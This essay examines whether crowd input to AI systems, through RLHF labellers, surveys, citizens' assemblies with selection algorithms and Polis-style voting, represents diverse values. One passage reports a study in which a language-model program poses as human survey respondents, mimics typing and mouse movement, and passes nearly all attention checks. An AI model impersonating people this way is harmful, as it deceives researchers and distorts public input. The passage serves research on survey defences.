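# Whether crowd participation in AI decisions represents diverse values

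## What does it mean for a crowd to bring its values into an AI decision?

Crowd participation in AI decisions means asking many people, most of them not specialists, to help decide how an AI system should behave or to judge its output. Developers, governments and online platforms all do this. The participants may be a sample of a country's residents, the users of a website, or paid workers who compare a chatbot's answers. Some processes have them vote on short statements, some bring them together to talk, and others only collect ratings.

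The usual argument for involving a crowd is that, by default, a small share of the people affected by AI decisions make them. *Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project's page on its public input pilots, makes this point. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) makes it too, from the perspective of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. If they are right, a crowd could bring in values that the few decision-makers do not hold or have never thought about. More modestly, it could check that the system behaves as those few intended. People call both of these participation, and only the details of the procedure show which one is happening.

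### From a view to an outcome

Four steps lie between a person's view and an outcome. Someone recruits the participants, and someone decides what to ask them. An aggregation rule then turns their individual judgements into one result. Finally, that result may or may not affect the decision.

A view can drop out at any of the four points. Suppose a developer wants public input on how its chatbot should answer questions about symptoms. Some people who live a day's travel from the nearest clinic think "see a doctor" is useless advice for them, and they would rather have a direct answer, even if it might be wrong.

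- **Recruitment.** The developer uses an online survey panel, and hardly any of these people belong to it.
- **Question.** The survey asks whether the chatbot should be more cautious or less cautious. The few remote residents who did join can tick "less", but their actual view is that caution should depend on whether the user can reach a doctor, and the form has no box for that.
- **Combination.** Say the survey does let people write their own statements, and 60 of 1,000 participants back the one about distance. The aggregation rule keeps the ten statements with the most votes, and this one comes fortieth.
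- **Effect.** Say the statement makes the list after all. The developer publishes the list, thanks everyone, and trains its next model on the guidelines it already had.

These losses need different repairs. Recruiting a better panel doesn't help if the form has no box for what people want to say, and a fairer voting rule can't add a statement that nobody was there to write. The early losses are also hard to detect later, because someone who looks only at the final tally sees a large majority for caution and no sign that anyone had a reason to object.

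### Setting a rule and checking it

The developer of the same chatbot might set a rule that it must decline to suggest a dose of any prescription medicine, then show 100 people a batch of refusals and ask whether each one follows the rule. This is oversight, meaning participation that checks whether an AI system's output meets a standard already set. Participants should give the same marks whether they think the rule is cruel or sensible. If two participants' marks differ, at least one of them has probably misread the rule or the refusal, or else the rule is unclear.

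Now the developer asks the same 100 people what the rule should be. This is value input, which means participation that helps decide what an AI system should do or which trade-offs it should make. The developer now needs to hear the disagreement that counted as a fault in the first exercise.

The crowd is the same in both cases, so its size and variety don't show which kind of participation is taking place. A varied crowd may well be better at oversight, because one person will catch a breach that others miss. That would make oversight more accurate, but it wouldn't change the rule being enforced.

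Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) draw nearly the same distinction for language datasets in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They separate projects that encourage annotators to record their own beliefs from projects that have annotators apply one belief, set in advance by the guidelines. They don't rank one above the other, and someone who wants a model to apply a single rule consistently has good reason to choose the second. They advise aiming explicitly for one of the two and documenting how the annotation was done. This is sensible because a finished table of labels looks much the same either way.

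### How people's judgements enter a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text, and further training then shapes how it answers. The best-known way to involve people in this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

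The other method uses a constitution, a written list of principles for training or guiding a language model. The model revises its own answers using the principles and learns from the revisions. A model also picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices replace human comparisons. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, while one from an AI costs less than a cent.

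A crowd can influence the first method by choosing between answers, and the second by writing or choosing principles. Often no crowd writes the principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote its January 2026 constitution itself and sought feedback from outside experts. It had earlier trained a model on principles that about a thousand Americans helped to write.

Asking people to compare AI responses and choose the ones they like does not necessarily put the crowd in charge, as the case of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, suggests. OpenAI's researchers discussed this openly in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in a section on whom they were aligning the model to. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with the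 researchers on a trial task, which must have tended to remove people who saw things differently. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. The requests that contractors judged came from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees.

Even within this group, contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To save money, most comparisons had only one labeller each, so the data could seldom show where a second person would have chosen differently.

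The contractors seem to have been both setting values and checking the model against OpenAI's. The researchers accept that some tasks required value judgements, which a contractor's background could affect. But they had also told contractors to reward "epistemic humility" (admitting the limits of what one knows). They suspect this is partly why the finished model hedged on easy questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, though they did not run an experiment to confirm it. If they are right, the contractors passed on to the model a value that the researchers had chosen.

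The contractors had a lot of influence at the fourth step because their choices directly shaped the model. It is uncertain whether they brought any values that the researchers didn't already hold.

### Resembling people and acting on their views

Whether a more representative group than the 40 contractors would have fixed the problem depends on what "representative" means. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and two of them matter most for crowds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, descriptive representation means resembling the people represented, in appearance, interests or experiences, and is judged by how accurate the likeness is. Substantive representation means acting on people's behalf, and is judged by whether the resulting policies serve their interests.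 Theorists disagree about whether to determine those interests from what people say they want or by some objective measure.

For a crowd, descriptive representation means sample match, or how closely the participants resemble the population they stand for on stated attributes. Output representation is how closely the result of a process (statements, rules, model behaviour) reflects its participants' views. This is closer to Pitkin's substantive sense but narrower, because it covers only the views of the people who took part.

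A sample can match a population only "on stated attributes", because no sample can mirror a population in every respect. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) illustrates this with a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which the founders of a world congress cannot settle whether a delegate stands for cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards. Whoever picks the attributes is judging which differences between people matter. In the clinic example, a panel could match the country on age, sex and income and still contain almost nobody who lives far from a doctor.

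How well a sample matches the population also doesn't determine how its answers are used. Chasalow and Levy describe how American crop statistics once relied on volunteer reporters, whom officials valued for their knowledge of farming rather than for how well they represented farmers in general. Probability sampling, which promised a more representative sample, later replaced them. But random selection ruled out lasting relationships with the people who supplied the figures, and under the New Deal the figures served government planning more than they served farmers. Chasalow and Levy see the same danger in machine learning, where "participation-washing" can make a decision seem legitimate even though participants gain nothing from it.

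A legal advocate who shares few attributes with an affected group may still defend its rights better than a random member could, though Chasalow and Levy add that people who stand in for a community may misjudge what it wants. A closely matched sample is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a view to count, but it makes it more likely that at least one participant holds that view.

### A test for broadening

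This suggests that participation broadens the values in a decision if it adds a view that would otherwise have been absent and that view changes the outcome, whatever the make-up of the crowd.

The notation of Bachmann and colleagues helps to make this exact. They treat an AI system as a function *f*. It takes a request *X* and the stated preferences *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ of *n* stakeholders, by which they mean everyone the system affects apart from the company that controls it, and it returns an output:

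*Y* = *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ)

A system whose output stays the same whatever its stakeholders prefer treats them all equally, because it ignores them all. Bachmann and colleagues use this case to show that equal treatment alone is a weak requirement. The test for broadening is stricter. Including a view must change the outcome, and the view must be one the developer would not have included anyway.

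Both halves are hard to apply. Language models give varying answers to the same request, so a fair comparison needs many answers. Knowing what a developer would have done without the crowd is even harder. An earlier set of guidelines or a second model trained without public input can serve as the comparison, but many projects have neither. For example, contractors clearly changed InstructGPT, but nobody trained an otherwise identical model on the researchers' own choices to see what the contractors had added.

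The test also doesn't measure whether a view is good. A view can be new to the decision and change the outcome but still make the system worse. A process that fails the test can still be worth running, for instance if it confirms that the public accepts a rule the developer had already written.

### Where in development people could have a say

"The outcome" has been a single thing so far, but building an AI system involves a long series of decisions. Bachmann and colleagues list the points at which the people affected could have a say:

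- **Permitting the use:** whether anyone should build a system for this purpose at all, and on what conditions.
- **Data:** which material to collect for training, and what to exclude as harmful.
- **Labels:** which categories annotators apply, and what to do when annotators disagree.
- **Architecture:** the technical design. Few people have opinions about this as such, but many may care about its energy use or about whether anyone can explain the system's outputs.
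- **Objectives and metrics:** how to trade accuracy against safety, fairness or cost.
- **Fine-tuning:** the stage at which developers use human comparisons and constitutions.
- **Evaluation and deployment:** what a system must achieve before release, and whether it has done so.
- **Behaviour in use:** which sources a deployed system may draw on, and how it should handle conflicts between its principles.

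They argue that meaningful collective control requires attention to all of these points. Actual projects cover far fewer. InstructGPT's contractors reached two of them by supplying labels for fine-tuning. The Collective Intelligence Project lists five pilots on its 2023 roadmap. One, with OpenAI, asked the American public which risks to measure, which is a question about evaluation. In another, a thousand Americans worked on principles for Anthropic, which gave them a say in fine-tuning. A third, with the licensing organisation Creative Commons, concerned training data. The other two, one with policymakers from a White House summit and one with Taiwan's digital ministry, dealt with policy rather than any particular system. None of the five focused on whether a developer should build a given system at all. Five pilots from one organisation are a small basis for a general claim, but one would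 expect projects of this sort to cover the most points.

There are practical reasons for this. Bachmann and colleagues concede that most of the people affected are not experts, and that developers can easily cite technical requirements to set public opinion aside, especially on architecture. They suggest deliberative councils, or advocacy groups with enough technical knowledge to speak for the public.

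The number of points a project touches is only a rough guide to its influence, because some points matter much more than others. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so a crowd that controlled that document would have more say than one that gave advice at all eight points. Choices others had already made would still limit that crowd. For example, people who live far from a clinic might get a principle about distance adopted, then find that the developer had trained the model on very little text in their language.

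## Who ends up in the crowd?

People decide for themselves whether to accept an organiser's invitation to take part, and most usually don't. This self-selection matters when the people who accept hold different views from those who refuse. The size of the problem depends partly on how organisers recruit. Most use an open invitation, a paid online panel or a civic lottery.

### Three ways to recruit

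An open invitation is a link or notice that anyone can answer. It is cheap and formally excludes nobody, but in practice people have to hear about it, care about the topic and feel at ease online. Perrault and Zhang (2019), in *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation Experience*, note that most online deliberation projects had relied on volunteers, who may be more engaged and better with technology, so older people in particular are left out. Organisers also have no record of who saw the invitation and ignored it, so they can't calculate a response rate.

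A paid panel is a list of people who have agreed to answer surveys for money. Organisers can set quotas, which are minimum and maximum numbers for groups such as women or people over 60. Perrault and Zhang used a panel of more than 20,000 citizens to recruit for an online discussion of Singapore's population policy. They based their quotas on the census and emailed members of any group that was falling short. The 2,006 people who completed the first survey matched the country overall on gender, ethnicity, housing, age, education and income. The next stage was three weeks of discussion, which paid 50 Singapore dollars (about US$37) plus up to 30 more for active participants. Only 510 people took part, and they no longer fully matched the population.

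Quotas also can't reach people who never join a panel. For *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues surveyed 1,151 people in the UK through Prolific, a large online panel. About 61% had a university degree and only eight had no qualifications, surely a far smaller share than in the UK population.

In a civic lottery, organisers invite a random sample of thousands of people. Those who are willing form a pool of volunteers, from which a second random draw picks the final panel, subject to quotas. The result is a mini-public, a small group that resembles a population on chosen traits, learns about an issue and discusses it. Unlike the other two methods, a civic lottery gives everyone the same chance of being invited. But typically only 2 to 5% of those invited accept. According to Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New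 Mathematics of Democracy*, an unadjusted draw from the volunteers would tend to produce a panel that is too old and too educated. People who work weekends or distrust the government are presumably missing too, though that is harder to check.

### How a lottery meets its quotas

When the pool of volunteers is skewed, quotas conflict with giving everyone an equal chance of selection. Suppose ten people volunteer for a panel of four. Eight have degrees, but only half the population does, so the organisers want two graduates and two non-graduates. Without quotas, each volunteer would have a 40% chance of a seat. With quotas, both non-graduates are certain to serve, and each graduate has a 25% chance. The most an organiser can do is keep the chances as equal as the quotas allow.

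Real lotteries have several overlapping quotas, which makes even finding a valid panel hard. Older programs filled one seat at a time, picking at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. They usually found a valid panel but didn't control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, ran one such program, LEGACY, on data from ten real assemblies, and in nine of them it gave some volunteers almost no chance. These tended to be people with several over-represented traits, since each of them would take a place in several categories that had too many volunteers.

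Their replacement, LEXIMIN, works with whole panels:

1. It starts with a few panels that each meet every quota.
2. It finds the fairest lottery over those panels. This means giving each panel a probability such that the volunteer with the lowest chance of serving has as high a chance as possible. It breaks ties by raising the second-lowest chance, then the third, and so on.
3. It searches for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer. If it finds one, it adds the panel and goes back to step 2.
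4. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel at random, using the probabilities it has worked out.

In the example, the program might start with a single panel containing both non-graduates and graduates 1 and 2. The other six graduates then have no chance of selection, so it adds panels with graduates 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. If each of the four panels has a 25% chance of being drawn, each graduate has a 25% chance of selection, and no lottery can do better. There are 28 panels that meet the quotas, but these four are enough. Carathéodory's theorem, a result in geometry, guarantees that a small set of panels is always enough, which makes the method practical when there are too many valid panels to list.

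LEXIMIN gives the volunteers least likely to be chosen a much better chance than LEGACY does. One assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal chance of selection would have been 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance under LEGACY and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 26% to 65% of an equal chance. Organisers have adopted the newer methods quickly. Flanigan and Volić report that organisers used Panelot, a free website that hosts many of these tools, to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

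In the example, however, graduates 1 and 2 serve either together or not at all. Flanigan and Volić describe newer algorithms that choose panels as randomly as possible, partly to avoid such pairings. Quotas on single traits also don't guarantee combinations, so a panel with enough women and enough young people might have few young women.

A bigger limitation is that LEXIMIN is fair only to people who volunteered. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, had earlier tried to give everyone in the population a nearly equal chance. Say person *i* would accept an invitation with probability *q*ᵢ. If the panel has *k* seats, their algorithm gives each member of the pool this chance of selection:

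*π*ᵢ = *k* · (1/*q*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/*q*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over everyone in the pool. A volunteer who had a 1% chance of accepting is then five times as likely to get a seat as one who had a 5% chance, which cancels out the difference in how often such people volunteer.

Nobody observes *q*ᵢ, however, and organisers collect data only on people who joined. The 2020 paper estimates *q*ᵢ by comparing the pool with a public survey of the general population. Two people with the same recorded traits would get the same estimate, even if one trusts the organisers and the other doesn't. The method also assumes that every *q*ᵢ is above zero. Someone who would never accept is not in the pool, so they cannot be selected from it.

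### What weighting can repair

Surveys have the same problem, and the usual fix is to count some answers more than others. Take a country that is half urban and half rural, and a survey with 800 urban and 200 rural respondents. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

- urban: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625
- rural: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

The 800 urban respondents now count as 500 people, and so do the 200 rural ones. The balance is right, but half the result depends on only 200 people. A standard formula gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would provide about the same precision:

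(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640

So the organisers paid for 1,000 respondents and got the precision of 640, which raises the margin of error on a 50% result from about 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points. If this loss of precision were the only effect of a skewed sample, self-selection would be a fairly minor problem.

Weighting also assumes that the rural people who answered think like the rural people who didn't. Suppose 30% of rural residents distrust technology companies so much that they never answer surveys about AI, and 90% of them want a medical chatbot to give direct answers instead of sending everyone to a doctor. Among the other 70%, only 40% want that. A majority of rural residents, 55%, therefore want direct answers (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40%), but the survey result would be 40%. Giving rural respondents a weight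 of 2.5, or any larger weight, would make that 40% count for more in the total without correcting it.

If a few of the distrustful residents had answered, weighting could have helped, but only if the survey asked about distrust and the organisers knew how common it was in the population, which census data doesn't measure. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but leave the bias in place. This problem seems especially serious for AI, because attitudes to technology companies probably affect both whether people take part and what they would say.

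### Which traits to match

Quotas and weights can only balance traits that organisers choose to measure, usually demographic ones. To find out whether these traits make people feel represented, Kalayci and colleagues showed respondents pairs of invented candidates for a citizens' assembly and asked which would better represent them, as someone with a similar background, experiences and concerns.

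Every candidate's profile listed gender, age group, ethnicity, education, disability, region and type of area. In the first survey, 1,151 people each made five choices for a general assembly and five for a climate assembly. Profiles for the general assembly also gave the candidate's political party, while those for the climate assembly gave the candidate's concern about climate change instead. In a second survey, 576 people each made ten choices for a climate assembly, using profiles that gave both party and climate concern. Each trait was randomly set to match the respondent's own about half the time, so the researchers could measure how much a mismatch lowered a candidate's chances of being chosen.

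Party mattered most for the general assembly. For the climate assembly, climate concern mattered most when profiles left out party. When profiles showed both, party mattered most, followed by climate concern, and both mattered more than any demographic trait. Demographics still mattered, and seemed to matter more to some respondents than others. In the general task, a candidate from a different age group lost about 21 percentage points among respondents aged 16 to 29, compared with 10 to 12 points among older respondents, though the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

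A simple model that used only the seven demographic traits correctly predicted 60% of the choices in the second survey, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding party and climate concern raised this to 69%, which still left nearly a third of choices wrongly predicted. When the researchers asked what else would help, the most common suggestion, from 27 people, was qualities such as listening and openness, which ordinary quotas don't cover.

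The respondents all belonged to one British online panel and chose between imaginary individuals. People might judge a whole assembly differently. One respondent doubted that ethnicity, gender or disability should decide who represented *them*, but still wanted an assembly to include those groups.

Demographic quotas may also balance opinions, since demographics and opinions often go together. Kalayci and colleagues tested this by using LEXIMIN to draw 250 panels of 40 from the first survey's respondents under each of several sets of quotas. They compared each panel's mix of climate concern with the mix among all 1,151 respondents. The table converts the panels' average error into the number of members who would have to be replaced for a panel to match.

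| Quotas on | Seats out of place (of 40) |
|---|---|
| nothing (random draw) | 3.8 |
| demographics | 3.8 |
| demographics and party | 3.6 |
| demographics, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did not make panels more representative of the pool on climate concern, and party quotas barely did, even though party and concern were moderately associated. Real assemblies may well be less representative, because the experiment compared panels with the pool they were drawn from and so left out self-selection. If people who worry about the climate are keener to join a climate assembly, the pool will overrepresent them, and a panel could meet every demographic quota and still do the same.

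This is a good argument for quotas on the most relevant opinion, at least where organisers can measure it. They need a reliable estimate of how common each opinion is, and volunteers can misstate an opinion more easily than their age if they think it will get them selected. Each extra quota can also make the chances of selection less equal. For a question about AI, organisers also have to know in advance what matters. In the medical chatbot example, the distance people lived from a clinic mattered, but organisers who had thought to measure it would have had little need for a crowd to raise it.

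### Mirroring the public or over-sampling some of it

Many organisers want a crowd that mirrors the population. The case for this is that each person has an equal claim to a say, and organisers don't have to decide whose interests count for more. A vote by such a crowd also gives some idea of how the whole public would vote.

A panel that mirrors the population contains very few people from small groups. If 2% of the population lives far from a clinic, a random panel of 40 has a 45% chance of including none of them. If it includes one, that person may be untypical and has to argue for the group's needs alone. Organisers can address this by over-sampling, which means recruiting more people from such a group than its share of the population would give. Google DeepMind's STELA study (2024) went further and held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to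 learn what they wanted from AI systems. Recruiting several people from one group also lets organisers find out where its members disagree.

Over-sampling has its own drawbacks. Somebody must decide which groups qualify, and a simple count of votes will overstate support for those groups' views. In a survey, organisers can recruit extra people from a group and then weight their answers down, which gives both a detailed picture of the group and a fair overall result. This doesn't work in a discussion, because organisers can't weight down an argument that has already persuaded other participants.

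The right way to sample people probably depends on the purpose. If a developer wants to find considerations it has missed, it makes sense to over-sample the people most likely to know about them. If everyone already understands the options and the crowd only has to choose between them, a sample that matches the population is easier to defend.

### An open call followed by a lottery

Organisers can also combine methods. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes one such trial in the London borough of Camden. Demos, a British think tank, runs the €1 million Waves project with Camden and South Staffordshire councils and other partners to see whether AI tools can bring more people into public deliberation. In the Camden trial, which is about adult social care, more than 1,200 residents answered an open question about what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. The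 organisers then randomly selected 41 of those residents to reflect the borough's population, and this group discussed the topic over three online sessions, starting from the priorities the 1,200 had named. Next, the wider public comments on the group's ideas, and then the group meets again to reach conclusions. The comment stage was still open in January 2026, so there were no final results.

The design improves on a lottery alone because a concern held by only a few residents can get onto the agenda even if none of them wins a seat, and people outside the group can object before it finishes. But the 41 came from people who had already answered the open question, so anyone who missed or ignored it had no chance of selection. The lottery could correct the mix of ages or neighbourhoods only among those who responded, and would miss, for example, a full-time carer with no time for council surveys,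 whose views on social care would be worth having.

### Respondents who are not people

Some respondents recruited online may also be AI. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys using a language model, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini. It starts with an invented person's age, education, income and other details, and remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent. It pauses as if reading, moves the mouse like a human and makes typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions used to catch bots and careless people. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Asked for the capitals of American states, it got 95.5% right when posing as a postgraduate and 30% when posing as someone who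 hadn't finished high school.

A program like this can fill any quota, because it can give the demographic details of whichever group the organisers are short of. The sample would then match the population better on paper without adding anyone's view. The program could also bring in a developer's values. On a questionnaire about people's appetite for social chaos, it never endorsed two of the items, and Westwood thinks this was probably due in part to the model's safety training. So a developer that surveyed the public to find values it lacked might get answers shaped by an existing model's training.

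Researchers dispute how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a managed panel for months. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check the result independently. One of them works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. They still seem right on their main point, that Westwood showed an AI can pass as a respondent but didn't show that many do. Westwood himself says that nobody has a precise measure of the problem.

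It is less clear what panels have done since. Rothschild and colleagues list defences at Prolific and CloudResearch, another panel company: lasting respondent identities, records of behaviour across surveys, device checks and searches for suspicious patterns across many respondents. They don't say which, if any, are new. Verasight, a survey firm, took the warning more seriously in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025). It noted that AI agents also answer substantive questions differently from humans, which would bias results. None of this shows how many fake respondents get through.

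An open web link is probably the easiest of the three methods to infiltrate, since there is usually no account history to check. A lottery that posts letters to real addresses and then has people meet face to face would be much harder to infiltrate, though organizers still have to persuade more than 2 to 5% of those invited to come.

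## How do platforms find agreement by having people vote on each other's statements?

In an ordinary survey the organisers write all the questions, which is how the survey in the clinic example missed the remote residents' view. An open forum lets people raise their own points, but nobody can read thousands of comments. Polis, open-source software first developed in 2012, is a compromise in which participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software uses the votes to show where they agree. Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations made Polis well known, and the thousand Americans who worked on principles for Anthropic used it too.

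### Collecting the votes

A Polis conversation starts with a question and some seed statements, which the organisers write so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can add a statement of up to 140 characters, but nobody can reply to one. The software's makers argue in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) that leaving out replies makes it harder to drag a conversation off topic. Organisers can have a moderator approve each new statement before it appears, or publish everything and remove bad statements afterwards.

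The votes go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most of the table usually stays empty, because people stop voting long before they run out of statements. In September 2025 Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, held a discussion about AI in public services on Voxit, a platform based on Polis. According to Sitra's *Summary*, 6,429 people cast 352,929 votes on 194 statements, which would fill about 28% of the table.

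The software therefore has to choose which statements each person sees. Polis picks them at random, but gives each statement a weight that makes it more or less likely to come up:

priority = [*a* · (1 − *p*) · (1 + *E*) · (1 + 8 / 2^(*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes a statement has so far, *a* and *p* are the estimated shares of voters who agree and who pass, and *E* measures how strongly the statement separates participants. The last factor gives new statements a boost that fades as votes come in.

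### Finding opinion groups

Polis then sorts participants into opinion groups, which are clusters of people who vote alike, whatever their demographics:

1. It fills each gap in the table with the average vote on that statement.
2. It finds the two directions in which participants' votes differ most and uses them to place everyone on a flat map. This technique is called principal component analysis.
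3. It divides the people on the map into clusters. It tries two, three, four and five clusters and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best separated ones.

It generally leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes. In the Finnish discussion, 27% of participants ended up in no group.

The map loses a lot of detail. When vTaiwan asked people in 2015 how Taiwan should treat Uber, Polis found one group in favour of Uber and one against. The first direction on the map captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second 6%, so the map left out nearly three-quarters of it. Somebody's view on a side issue might have had no effect on which group Polis put them in.

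The number of groups is also less certain than it looks. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous groups, so the final groups depend partly on that history. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes without it, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations he could compare, usually upwards. He doesn't claim that his numbers are better. The grouping method also never tests a single group, so even a crowd that broadly agrees is likely to be shown as divided.

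### How Remesh differs

Remesh is a commercial platform that governments, charities and companies use for similar purposes. Organisers ask an open question, and each participant types an answer and then votes on a selection of other people's answers. With a thousand participants there may be a thousand answers, so each person sees only a small fraction of them.

Remesh uses a statistical model to predict the missing votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the general technique, in which a model represents each person and each comment by their pattern of votes and uses those patterns to infer the missing ones. If two people voted the same way on 20 answers and one of them likes the next answer, the model will probably predict that the other will too.

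Predicting the missing votes gives every answer an estimated level of support across the whole crowd. But when someone agrees with similar people on most things and differs on one, the prediction for that one is likely to be wrong. Polis has a milder version of this problem because it uses filled-in votes to draw the map but only real votes to score statements.

### Scoring agreement across groups

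To rank statements, Polis first estimates the chance that a member of group *g* agrees with statement *c*:

*P*(*g*, *c*) = (1 + agree votes in *g*) / (2 + all votes in *g*)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they make little difference after a few dozen votes. Group-aware consensus is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

*C*(*c*) = *P*(*g*₁, *c*) × *P*(*g*₂, *c*) × …

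You can read the score as the chance that people drawn at random, one from each group, would all agree.

In a conversation with groups of 708 and 386 people, a statement backed by 95% of the first group and 40% of the second has about 76% support overall, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement backed by 86% of both groups scores 0.74. If 95% of the smaller group but only 10% of the larger group supports a statement, it scores about 0.10. That score would stay the same if the smaller group grew to 708 people, because the formula doesn't include group size. A high score therefore requires strong support from both groups.

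The number of groups affects a statement's score. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.59 if there are five. Splitting a group can even reverse a ranking without anyone changing their vote. Suppose statements A and B each have 90% support in one group, while in the other group A has 72% and B has 70%. A leads by 0.65 to 0.63. If the software splits the second group into equal halves, A might have 100% support in one half and 44% in the other, while B has 70% in both. B would then lead by 0.44 to 0.40.

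In the Finnish discussion, Voxit found an AI-cautious group of 3,799 people and an AI-positive group of 868. The table applies the formula to voting percentages that Sitra published. The overall figures cover members of the two groups who voted on each statement.

| Statement (shortened) | AI-positive | AI-cautious | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human must review AI-assisted decisions and take responsibility | 88% | 91% | 90% | 0.80 |
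| Support Finnish and European AI development | 90% | 66% | 73% | 0.59 |
| AI must not make decisions affecting livelihood, legal protection or health | 45% | 90% | 77% | 0.40 |
| AI may summarise my health and medication to speed up a doctor's appointment | 78% | 14% | 33% | 0.11 |

A simple count would put the ban on AI decisions above support for European AI. Group-aware consensus puts it well below.

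### Is bridging a good idea?

Ranking statements like this is a form of bridging, which favours items approved across groups that usually disagree. Small and colleagues defend it as protection against a majority overriding a minority. In Finland the AI-cautious outnumbered the AI-positive by more than four to one, so a simple count would mostly have reflected what the cautious group wanted.

Bridging also makes the result less sensitive to who turns up. Sitra didn't try to recruit a sample that mirrored Finland, and the balance between the two groups may be different in the country than among the participants. If twice as many AI-cautious people had joined, overall support for the ban would have risen, but its bridging score would have stayed about the same, provided the newcomers voted like the group's existing members and the clusters didn't change. This is useful because self-selection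 is hard to correct, but it doesn't help groups that stayed away entirely.

The main objection to bridging is that it can leave out demands specific to one group. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, warn that it could make moderate comments more visible while people with more ideological views go unrepresented. They imagine a forum for fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks, where the only posts both sides like are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both. Bridging would rank posts about him above what most fans came to discuss. In Finland, the wish for AI health summaries had strong support among AI-positive participants but almost no chance of a high score.

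Statements that everyone approves of can also be bland. The Finnish statement with the most agreement, at 97%, was that schools or parents should teach under-18s to find information without AI as well as with it, which probably told policymakers little they didn't already know. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a measure of common ground should account for how much an issue matters in the discussion as well as how many people approve. Small and colleagues similarly planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them. But groups can also agree on fairly specific demands. In the Uber conversation, both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance.

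I would add a limit that matters for small minorities: the formula protects only groups that the clustering has found.

 

Suppose the 60 people in the clinic example belong to a group of 700, and they all reject a statement that everyone else in the group likes. The group's support is still 91%, so the statement can rank near the top. A minority that splits from the majority on the main issue gets its own group, but a small minority with a single unusual concern probably doesn't.

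Polis keeps some of these demands in a second list, which shows the statements that each group's members are much more likely to agree with than everyone else is. AI-positive Finns were between five and six times as likely as the AI-cautious to accept AI health summaries, so that statement would rank high on their list. Minority demands disappear only if organisers pass on the consensus list alone. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, says that organisers usually pass both consensus and divisive statements on to a further discussion.

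### Seeds, moderators and early voters

All these scores depend on which statements people get to vote on. In the median conversation that Gelauff studied, organisers wrote 23 seed statements before voting opened, and seeds made up about 18% of the final set. Seventy percent of the seeds won agreement from most voters, compared with 84% of the approved statements that participants wrote. Gelauff couldn't tell whether this was because organisers were more willing to put contested positions to a vote or because participants felt pressure to write things the majority would like.

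Moderators have more obvious power. They rejected about 45% of participants' statements across the 112 conversations that Gelauff sorted by type, though a few large conversations account for much of this and the typical rate was lower. Polis doesn't tell people whether a moderator accepted their statement. Rejected statements that had already collected at least ten votes had drawn more passes than comparable statements, but not clearly more disagreement. This suggests that moderators were mostly removing confusing or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones, though the evidence doesn't cover statements that nobody saw.

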